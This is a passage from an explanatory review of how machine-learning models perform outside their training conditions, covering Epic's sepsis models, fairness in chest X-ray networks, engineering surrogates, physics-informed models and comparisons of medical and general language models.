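Some models perform well in other hospitals. The deterioration and intensive-care models nearly matched Epic's figures. The end-of-life tool also predicts death, but its results were much worse than advertised. This suggests that the other two models did not do well simply because hospitals record deaths and intensive-care transfers more uniformly than sepsis, which depends on the definition used. A sepsis model from Duke University, Sepsis Watch, also did well. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through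 multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in a community health system and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites.

### Retraining the sepsis model on local data

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply to the meta-analysis. A spokesperson said most of the studies had tested first-generation models, the current sepsis model can adapt to each site, and researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally.

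The validation the spokesperson meant was *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital encounters, 3.3% of them involving sepsis. The new model's AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The first version ran silently on the same encounters and scored lower at every site, between 0.65 and 0.84.

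Epic's reply is therefore fair for the current sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second. The new results also do not show that a sepsis model can move to a new hospital unchanged. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before it was tested on later patients at the same hospitals, and nobody knows how it would have done without fine-tuning. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier design flaws, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from local data. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local training, which a small hospital may take a long time to collect.

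Even with local training, scores were not comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff who want to know whether sepsis will begin within the next 12 hours would have to deal with even more false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. The model also gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began before then, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

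### Why the results differ between hospitals

An external validation usually changes many things at once. Mount Sinai's patients in the X-ray study were on average 16 years older than those at NIH, and most of their images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's standard for labeling an image as positive was also looser than at the other two institutions, because its software counted any radiologist's report that mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed.

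A study at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, isolated the effect of the outcome definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version of Epic's new model silently on 198,494 encounters and scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
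|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUROC therefore changed by 0.09 even though the model, the patients and the equipment stayed the same. That is almost as large as the difference between the highest and lowest AUROCs across the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, which used the Sepsis-3 definition throughout.

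The mix of patients mattered even more. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Including these low-risk patients raises the AUROC. In Wong and colleagues' study, which also included emergency visits, the model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all stays lasted about five hours or less. Most earlier studies of the first version covered only admitted patients, so comparing their pooled AUROC of 0.65 with the new model's 0.82 to 0.92 exaggerates the improvement.

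Researchers also have to choose when a prediction counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports external AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for Epic's first model. Dutta and colleagues describe two studies with these same extremes. One found an AUROC of 0.62, which fell to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The other reached 0.83 by using billing codes to decide who had sepsis. The first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. The new model did better. At the four health systems, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 before any sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

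The nine-hospital study found that the first sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This comparison suggests possible causes but doesn't prove them. These features tend to occur together in large referral centres, so nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

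### Whether patients were better off

A model can rank patients well but make no difference to them, for instance if its alerts reach staff who have already started treatment. The four-system validation was designed to measure accuracy, not deaths or other outcomes. The live alerts may also have affected the accuracy measurement. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates did not change when the new model replaced the old one. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided this problem because staff did not see the alerts, which also meant that it could not have helped any patient.

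Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links Epic's sepsis model to better outcomes. In that before-and-after study, which used billing codes to identify sepsis, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model's first version. If staff also began to look more carefully for sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if no additional patient survived.

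### Corrections for demographic bias

A model can keep its overall accuracy in a new hospital while its errors shift from one group of patients to another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks to recognise four findings on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often a network missed disease. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over.

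Some of the networks had extra training to correct such gaps. One method gave more weight to groups with few images, and another penalised the network if its internal features revealed a patient's age, sex or race. On new images from Boston, the best corrections nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUROC, although they often made calibration differ more between groups.

Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC on the outside collections, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a finding and a demographic attribute. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the outside collections. The correlation was positive but weak in three combinations and at least moderately positive in the other eight. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98.

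The gap between groups can open because moving a model to another hospital reduces its accuracy more for one group than for another. One network, trained on Californian images to recognise X-rays without any disease, performed almost equally well for men and women there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men. A developer with data from only one hospital could not have predicted this. However, Yang and colleagues found that such a developer can improve fairness elsewhere, on average, by choosing the network whose features contain the least demographic information instead of the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

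Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found marked demographic biases across five international datasets in a model trained on images and text together. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require external validation of clinical AI, so a hospital may have to rely solely on the developer's claim that a model is fair.

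### Searching a dataset for shortcuts before training

Developers can look for some of these problems before they have a model or a second hospital. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that examines every attribute recorded with a dataset, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner. It measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the right answer (its utility) and how well a model can infer the attribute from the input (its detectability). An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. The source hospital in the pooled pneumonia data is an example, because it predicted the disease and a network could identify it from the image.

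Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled for cancer. They identified the year of collection and the height and width of the original image as the greatest risks, with detectability between 0.86 and 0.89. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no measurable association with the label. The image dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the photograph, and they remained detectable even after the researchers cropped and resized every image to the same format. In a simulation with an artificial attribute of similar utility, a model that relied on the attribute could lose about 0.2 of AUROC once its association with the label disappeared.

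The results were similar for other kinds of data. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. These can reflect what staff chose to measure, which is the same kind of cue that the kidney-injury models relied on.

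A trained model will not necessarily use an attribute with a high score, so Drenkow and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses for later tests. The method only covers recorded attributes. It could find the year and image size in the skin dataset because the accompanying data included them, but it would miss a ruler or an ink mark beside a lesion unless someone had noted which photographs contained one.

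## Engineering models tested beyond their training range

A surrogate model replaces a slow simulation program, such as one that calculates the stresses in a car part. Engineers still have that program, so they can choose designs at a set distance outside the training range, simulate them and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions. This is a more controlled test than external validation in a hospital, which usually changes many things at once.

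The same equations produce the training cases and the test cases, so the right answer to a given input does not change. If the input also includes everything that determines the result, the test isolates covariate shift. However, the test measures agreement with the simulation program, which may predict the physical part's behavior incorrectly.

### How models continue a curve beyond the data

The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Suppose a model has to learn this relation from speeds between 90% and 110% of the ship's design speed. If speed v and power are both expressed as fractions of their design values, the true curve is v³, and the line 1 + 3(v − 1) stays within 4% of it over the training range. At half the design speed, the ship needs 0.125 of its design power, but the line gives −0.5, which is impossible.

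*Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) explains that a model built from decision trees returns the value it learned at the edge of its training data for every input beyond that edge. Here it would predict about 0.73 at half speed, nearly six times the true power. Neural networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line. All of these models could look accurate on a random test set from the training range.

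### Four industrial simulations

In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) tested several types of neural network on four simulation tasks: rolling a hot metal slab into a sheet, bending sheet metal with a punch, finding the stresses in an electric motor's rotor at very high speed, and cooling electronics with a finned heatsink. For each task, experts named the input that mattered most, and the team split the simulations into two groups whose values for that input did not overlap. They trained the networks on one group and tested them on the other. They made easy, medium and hard splits, with the two groups differing more in the harder ones.

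The table gives errors for the medium split, averaged over all predicted quantities, such as temperature and stress. GraphSAGE, Transolver and PointNet are types of network. The last column shows the effect of domain adaptation, a form of training that also uses inputs from the new region.

| Task and network | Training region | New region | New region, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling, GraphSAGE | 0.024 | 0.261 | 0.199 |
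| Hot rolling, Transolver | 0.028 | 0.939 | 0.679 |
| Sheet metal, Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| Motor, Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Heatsink, PointNet | 0.428 | 0.490 | 0.365 |
| Heatsink, Transolver | 0.225 | 0.560 | 0.400 |

In hot rolling, GraphSAGE and Transolver were almost equally accurate in the training region. In the new region, GraphSAGE's error was about 11 times as high and Transolver's was more than 30 times as high. Yet Transolver was the best network for sheet metal and motors, where its error barely changed. An engineer who picked a network by its record on one task could therefore choose badly for another.

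An input's distance outside the training range is a poor predictor of how much harder the new region will be. Setinek and colleagues instead measured how easily a classifier could tell the two regions' simulated results apart, much as Ben-David and colleagues had done with inputs. On a scale from 0 to 2, the medium split scored about 1.77 for both hot rolling and heatsinks, 0.93 for sheet metal and 0.31 for motors. Errors rose most in the two tasks with the highest scores. However, the measure requires simulated results from the new region, and engineers usually use a surrogate to avoid computing those.

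In domain adaptation, engineers train the network with inputs from the new region but without the correct outputs. They can do this because they know which designs they want predictions for. During training, a penalty pushes the network to represent inputs from the old and new regions in a similar way. Setinek and colleagues tested four such methods, with several ways of choosing the final version of the network, in 1,508 training runs. The best combination for each network reduced the error in the new region by 18% to 29%, but no method was consistently best. In hot rolling, GraphSAGE's error was still ten times as high in the new region as in the old one. Using the new region's correct outputs to choose the version would have lowered that error only from 0.199 to 0.195.

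Adaptation also reduced errors in the training region, by 17% to 26%. The networks seem to have become more accurate in general, while the relative gap in error between the regions stayed much the same, so much of the gain may not have come from better extrapolation.

A model's average error can also fall while its predictions of the quantity engineers need get worse. In the sheet-metal task, engineers look at the stress along a line through the middle of the sheet. Adaptation reduced Transolver's average error but raised its error on this stress from 0.032 to 0.132.

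### A search that leads a model away from its data

In these simulations, the researchers chose how the test data would differ from the training data, but when a surrogate guides a search for something new, the search itself can cause such a shift. *Enhanced Conditional Generation of Double Perovskite by Knowledge-Guided Language Model Feedback* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for double perovskites, a family of crystals with possible uses in solar cells and batteries. A language model generated chemical formulas, and a classifier trained on known double perovskites predicted whether each compound would be stable. The researchers then checked the compounds with quantum-mechanical calculations.

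The researchers measured how far each proposed compound was from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. Three of the five requests produced familiar compositions, at an average distance of about 0.3 to 0.6. The other two, for compounds of sulphur or selenium and for oxides containing rare earths, produced compositions at a distance of around 1.6. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, was 0.85 to 0.88 on the familiar compositions and 0.4 to 0.5 on the unfamiliar ones. F1 also depends on the proportion of candidates that are stable, so a difference in that proportion may account for some of the fall. The samples were also small, as each version of the system generated only 30 compounds per request.

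Lee and colleagues then used the classifier's predictions to guide the search. This made little difference on familiar requests. On the request for sulphur or selenium compounds, the proposals averaged 0.38 electronvolts per atom above the most stable alternative, far more than the 0.05 that the researchers accepted as nearly stable. A version that replaced the classifier with a chemists' rule of thumb about the sizes of the atoms averaged 0.19. The comparison shows that a poor predictor can do more damage in a search than a single wrong prediction would, because each prediction influences which compound the system proposes next. It does not show how much of the difference the classifier caused, because the rule may have helped.

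### Tests with smaller losses

Some surrogate models work outside their training range. A continuum robot is a flexible arm, useful in surgery, that bends along its whole length when motors pull on its tendons. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on 80,000 simulated designs to predict the arm's shape from its dimensions, its material and the tension and routing of its tendons. They then raised every input above its training range, in four bands from 0–5% to 15–20%, with 1,000 designs in each.

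The networks were more accurate in the first band than inside the training range, reaching 97% in some cases against a baseline of about 90%. This was because some of the new arms were stiffer. A rod's resistance to bending grows with the stiffness of its material and the fourth power of its radius, so raising the material's stiffness and the radius by 5% each makes the rod about 28% harder to bend. A stiffer arm moves less, so its shape is easier to predict. Without this explanation, the result would look like successful extrapolation.

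Further outside the training range, three networks' errors grew exponentially, but the fourth's levelled off and stayed reasonable. The network that was most accurate inside the range, which an ordinary test would have favoured, became the least accurate outside it. Frieden and colleagues suspect that the way it represented the arm's orientation amplified small errors. The experiment moved each input in only one direction and by no more than 20%.

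Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, report a more encouraging case. They trained networks to predict how a two-dimensional pattern changes from one moment to the next, using only 100 simulations for each physical system. In one system, where two chemicals react and spread, the training simulations began with random disturbances and the new test simulations began with neat lines or blobs. A convolutional network, which calculates how each point changes using the values around it, had an average error of 0.028 on the familiar kind of starting pattern and 0.040 and 0.043 on the two new kinds, with all values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The network also handled a model of defects in crystals after training on dense tangles and testing on a few separate loops.

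Only the starting pattern changed, while the equations and their physical parameters stayed the same. If a system follows the same local rule everywhere, a starting pattern that looks new as a whole may consist largely of familiar pieces. That probably helps a network that works on small neighbourhoods, but it would not help if the rule changed, for example if a chemical reaction became faster. Other networks failed the same test. A vision transformer, which has to learn from data which parts of an image matter to each other, had errors of 67 and 206 on the new chemical patterns. It had already failed on familiar patterns, so its result reflects a shortage of training data as well as the shift.

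Learned weather models also predict how a physical pattern changes step by step, but the events that matter most are the rarest in their data. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues reported an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on models trained without the strongest tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites their work in connection with substantial shortcomings in forecasts of severe cyclones. These shortcomings raised the concern that AI models succeed only in conditions their training data cover well.

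The 2026 study then tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of them, fine-tuned on data from an operational forecasting system, outperformed a leading physics-based forecast in several respects, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. These results are compatible with the earlier concern, because a model can do well on cyclones that resemble past ones and still underestimate a storm stronger than any in its training data.

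### Whether built-in physics solves the problem

An engineer who knows that power rises with the cube of speed could build that rule into a model, which would then give the right answer at half speed. Kasahara and colleagues tested this remedy by predicting the annual fuel consumption that dry bulk carriers and container ships reported under EU rules between 2019 and 2021. One model was the engineering calculation behind the International Maritime Organization's official emissions inventories, which uses the cube law and fixed coefficients. Others kept the engineering equation but estimated some or all of its coefficients from the reports. Pure machine-learning models could fit any relation, and hybrids added a machine-learning correction to an engineering equation.

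Under conditions similar to those in the training data, the official calculation, which uses fixed physics, was the least accurate method. In 2021, the year held back for testing, it overestimated total fuel use by 6.5% for bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships, while every model fitted to data came within a few percent.

The ranking changed when the researchers trained each model on one type of ship and tested it on the other. Versions of the official calculation with just two fitted numbers had errors of only a few percent, whichever type they were trained on. Regressions that estimated all the coefficients of the engine-efficiency curve did worse, and the pure machine-learning models did worst. But when the researchers left the slowest or the fastest quarter of bulk carriers out of the training data and tested the models on those ships, models with the fixed cube law were inaccurate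 in both cases, and the more flexible ones did considerably better. For container ships, the fixed law remained accurate.

Regulators also want to know what would happen if ships slowed down. Under the cube law, a ship that sails 10% slower burns 27% less fuel per hour in its main engine. The voyage takes 11% longer, so it burns 19% less in total. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost no saving. More surprisingly, so did the regression that used the engineering equation with freely fitted coefficients. That equation makes fuel per hour proportional to

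w × (β₁ + β₂w + β₃w²)

where w is the load on the engine, which rises with the cube of speed, and the bracket describes how much fuel the engine needs per unit of power. With all three coefficients free, the fitted bracket fell so steeply as load increased that it cancelled most of the cube law. Fuel per hour became nearly proportional to speed, and fuel per mile hardly depended on it. Requiring the bracket to be flat at 78% load, where the engine is designed to be most efficient, fixes β₂ at −1.56β₃. With this constraint the regression followed the cube law closely.

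Most of these speeds were within the training range. At a 10% reduction, 6% of the cases were unusual for the main machine-learning models by Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of distance from the training data, compared with 5% by definition at normal speeds. When the researchers replaced the reported fuel with the output of the official calculation, some machine-learning models recovered the cube law exactly and others came fairly close. Extrapolation therefore explains only a small part of the flat response, and plausible measurement errors did not explain the rest. A model that accurately predicts fuel use for observed ships can still be wrong about the effect of changing their speed.

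It is uncertain whether the flexible models were wrong, because nobody observed the same ships sailing the same routes at the new speeds. The cube law served as the benchmark, but the data rejected the regression constraint that restored it. After a correction for waves, the constrained regression's predicted response to slower speeds shrank to about a third of its original size. In an illustrative example for bulk carriers, slowing down was worth the extra time at sea under the official calculation and the constrained regression, but not under the flexible models.

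The hybrids combine physics equations with machine learning while preserving the chosen relation between speed and fuel use. Their machine-learning part received neither speed nor anything calculated from it, so it could adjust a ship's overall fuel use but could not flatten the response to speed. When the researchers added speed as an input, the machine-learning part relearned some of the relation and weakened that response. The equation still limits how good a hybrid can be, and no hybrid predicted total fuel use better than the corresponding model without machine learning.

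Most other applications have much less evidence. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of models that detect faults in machines or predict when parts will fail. Researchers built physics into these models by training on simulated data, designing the network around a physical law, penalising predictions that broke the law, or connecting the network to a separate physical model. The studies consistently reported better predictions. But most of those that claimed better generalisation tested conditions within the span of the training data, and almost none directly tested new conditions, environments or machines.

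Even the reported gains are hard to attribute to physics. Many studies compared an elaborate new model with a simple old one, without testing the new model with its physics removed. In one study, the researchers fitted the constants of their fatigue and crack-growth laws to the complete dataset before setting some of it aside for testing, so those laws already contained information about the test cases. Models trained on additional simulations may do better simply because their training data cover a wider range of conditions. This benefits users, but only within the conditions the simulations cover.

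One exception is a diesel-engine model that combined sensor readings with the output of a physical simulation. It coped better with unseen engine speeds than a network that had only the sensor data. About half of the studies concern lithium-ion batteries and bearings. Engineers understand the physics of both well, and public data are plentiful, so the results may be better than the method would achieve on other equipment. If nobody has described mathematically how a machine wears out, there may be no suitable law to build into the model.

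A law can also stop applying, such as when a battery begins to age by a different mechanism. Braun and colleagues warn that a model tied to the old law may then give a narrow range of uncertainty around a wrong prediction. A maintenance team that relies on that range would have less reason to inspect the part. How often this happens is unknown because few of the studies examined how built-in physics affects uncertainty estimates.

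## Specialised and general language models compared on medical tasks

Developers train language models further on medical text in the hope of supplying medical knowledge the models lack, much as engineers build physics into a model to supply knowledge missing from its data. Whether this training works is a separate question from whether the specialist products clinicians use give better answers than the strongest general models. A small medical model can outperform the general model it came from and still be worse than a much larger general model. A commercial product may also owe its quality to its document library or prompt rather than to medical training.

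### Medical models and their base models

Comparing a medical model with its base model, the general model its developers started from, shows the effect of medical training most clearly. Developers have often made this comparison badly or not at all. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) examined how developers had first presented nine medical models. For three of the models, the developers reported no comparison with the base model. None of the nine teams had tested whether an improvement could be due to chance, and none had fully accounted for the wording of the prompt, although wording that suits one model can lower another's score.

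Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against their base models. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in each prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on training questions for each test. The medical models then led by an average of 1.6% on tests of medical knowledge but had no consistent lead on clinical notes.

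The type of medical text used in training may explain part of this result. Many developers had trained their models on journal articles from the PubMed database. Hospital notes have a different format, more shorthand and more grammatical mistakes, so they are a distribution shift for a model adapted to articles, even though both kinds of text are medical.

Another problem is that popular exam questions have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on the answers. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) used tests that were probably absent from the medical fine-tuning data. These included 140 multiple-choice case challenges from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The table gives the share of correct answers for five medical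 models and their general counterparts.

| Medical model | General model | JAMA, medical | JAMA, general | NEJM, medical | NEJM, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | 66.4% | 65.0% | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Med42-70B | Llama 2 70B | 52.9% | 45.7% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral 7B | 53.6% | 52.1% | 46.7% | 46.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 27.9% | 52.1% | 37.2% | 46.4% |
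| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 17.9% | 57.1% | 30.0% | 64.3% |

Med42 was clearly better than its counterpart on the NEJM cases, two models were about level with theirs, and two were much worse. The worst scores probably reflect failures to give a usable answer as well as missing knowledge. Another medical model, Meditron-7B, got 4.9% of the NEJM cases right, far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It had produced no comprehensible answers until the researchers rearranged the prompt.

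These pairs were also less closely matched than those of Jeong and colleagues. Jeong and colleagues list the plain version of Llama 3 8B as the base of OpenBioLLM-8B. Dorfner and colleagues instead compared OpenBioLLM-8B with a version that Llama's developer, Meta, had also trained to follow instructions, and compared BioMistral with a later version of Mistral than the one it came from. Some of the large differences in the last two rows may therefore come from the general models' better general training, not from harm done by medical training.

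OpenBioLLM-70B did about as well as its general counterpart, Llama 3 70B, on the case challenges, but much worse at recognising when long fictional patient records did not contain the answer to a question. It scored 62.9% on that test, compared with 91.7% for Llama 3 70B. A doctor who asked about a missing allergy record would be more likely to get an invented answer from the medical model. Medical training doesn't always have this effect, since JSL-MedMNX did better than Mistral on the same task.

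### A fine-tuned model that was more confident and less accurate

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models read an extract from a patient's record and had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model was right 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other task, the models had to decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, while random guessing would score 50%.

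UltraMedical was overconfident in both tasks. The answers it gave a high probability were right less often than that probability implied. This makes errors among its confident answers harder to find for anyone who uses confidence scores to decide which answers to check.

In the second task, UltraMedical alone was wrong in 368 cases, and in 367 of them it had called an ordinary term jargon. The general model tended to make the opposite mistake, missing everyday words that had a special clinical meaning. Training on medical text may lead a model to treat almost any word in a patient's record as technical.

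However, the labels in this task are questionable. Experts had marked all the terms as difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education, but Keng and Sun relabelled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to an everyday one in a dictionary. Some of the terms that UltraMedical was counted as getting wrong may therefore be difficult for laypeople. The finding of overconfidence is better supported because it also appeared in the definition task, but it comes from a single pair of small models.

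### How fine-tuning can make a model forget

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This happens because a network uses the same weights (its adjustable numbers) for many tasks, but fine-tuning adjusts them only to improve performance on the new data.

A model with a single weight w shows how fine-tuning on medical data can worsen performance on general tasks. Suppose its error on general tasks is (w − 1)² and its error on medical tasks is (w − 3)². General training sets w to 1, where the general error is 0 and the medical error is 4. Fine-tuning on medical data alone then moves w to 3. The medical error falls to 0, but the general error rises to 4, which the training objective does not penalise. If developers instead train on equal amounts of general and medical data, w settles at 2, where both errors are 1. They can also reach w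 = 2 without any general data by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

A real network has billions of weights, and training can often find values that suit both medical and general tasks, so forgetting is not inevitable. When forgetting does occur, it can also harm medical performance, because medical tasks require general abilities. For example, a model that has learned more about drugs is of little use if it can no longer follow an instruction to list only those safe in pregnancy.

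*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of three general models on 7.3 million medical documents selected from German web pages. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 59.1% to 64.9% on German medical tests, but the extra training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. The researchers then merged each trained model with its original version, using a more elaborate form of the averaging described above. This restored some of the lost ability and left Qwen's medical score at 65.3%. The adapted models also had new faults, such as mixing languages and giving longer answers than necessary.

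A model can score lower after fine-tuning without having lost knowledge. Keng and Sun measured how much each internal component of their two models contributed to an answer. Largely the same components carried the useful information in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to a few that favoured the answer "jargon". When they reduced the influence of those components, the medical model performed as well as the general one. In this case, fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model used its knowledge more than what it had stored.

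### Where medical training has helped

The German results suggest that extra training helps more when it supplies material the base model lacked. Qwen gained about six percentage points from German medical text, whereas a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, started at 71.9% and gained only 1.6 points before merging. Even without medical training, the larger model scored higher than the specialised version of Qwen. Doll and colleagues still see a use for small specialised models in German hospitals, where data protection rules can prevent staff from sending patient records to an outside service.

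Google's MedGemma models provide stronger evidence for specialisation, though this evidence comes from the company that built them. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes these models, which are versions of the general model Gemma 3 trained on medical text and images. The smallest MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, scored 64.1% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 52.4% for the matching Gemma. Its training had included other questions from MedQA. On MedXpertQA, a harder text-only test that was not used in its training, its lead was much smaller, at 14.2% against 11.6%. Its score on college biology fell from 77.8% to 70.8%. The team reports only minor losses on general benchmarks.

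The gains were larger for medical images. On chest X-rays from two collections not used to train MedGemma, the small model's F1 score rose from 32.6 to 48.1 on one and from 32.0 to 50.1 on the other. It also outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model, which scored 37.0 and 39.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the text questions of MedXpertQA, scoring 43.1% against 25.7% for the best MedGemma model. A likely reason is that general models learn from huge amounts of medical writing on the web but comparatively few X-rays with reliable labels. However, Gemini was also better than MedGemma at classifying skin conditions, so the specialised model does not always have an advantage on images.

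MedGemma also did well in an independent comparison of ten models on open questions about HIV care, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026). Its 27-billion-parameter version came third, behind the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three medical models were not consistently better than the seven general ones. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues caution that the models differed in more than specialisation, so the ranking is weak evidence of what medical training contributed. Isolating the effect of medical training is even harder with commercial products.

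### A hospital study that favoured general models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial tools that answer doctors' medical questions. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and colleagues compared both with general models. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise online, gives the results of its three tests:

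| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 tasks, out of 100) | Hospital queries (100, scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The exam results are the weakest evidence against the specialist products. Claude answered only three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the study's peer reviewers also warned that general models had been trained on answers to the benchmark questions. HealthBench has the same weakness, and a panel of three AI models scored the answers against criteria written by physicians.

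The NYU team added the third test in response to the reviewers. It used questions that doctors had put to the hospital's GPT service. Twelve physicians scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced each one. Three physicians assessed each answer. Spichak interviewed two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who both found this test the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that general models are more fluent and conversational, which could give them an advantage in such ratings.

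The specialist products scored about the same as the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but their comments on OpenEvidence and Google often mentioned incomplete answers and omissions that could affect safety.

UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the hospital queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. How much this lowered its average depends on how the graders marked refusals. If each refusal received the lowest mark of 1, the answers UpToDate gave must have averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. If the average excluded refusals, its answers had the lowest average in the test. Refusing may also be a sensible safeguard when a product has no good source for an answer, so an average that combines refusals with wrong answers can obscure whether a product tends to refuse or to answer wrongly.

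### A larger study that favoured OpenEvidence

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion about OpenEvidence. Their dataset, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without product names, and judged which was better on five criteria, including accuracy, or rated them about equal. 149 physicians from 36 US states took part.

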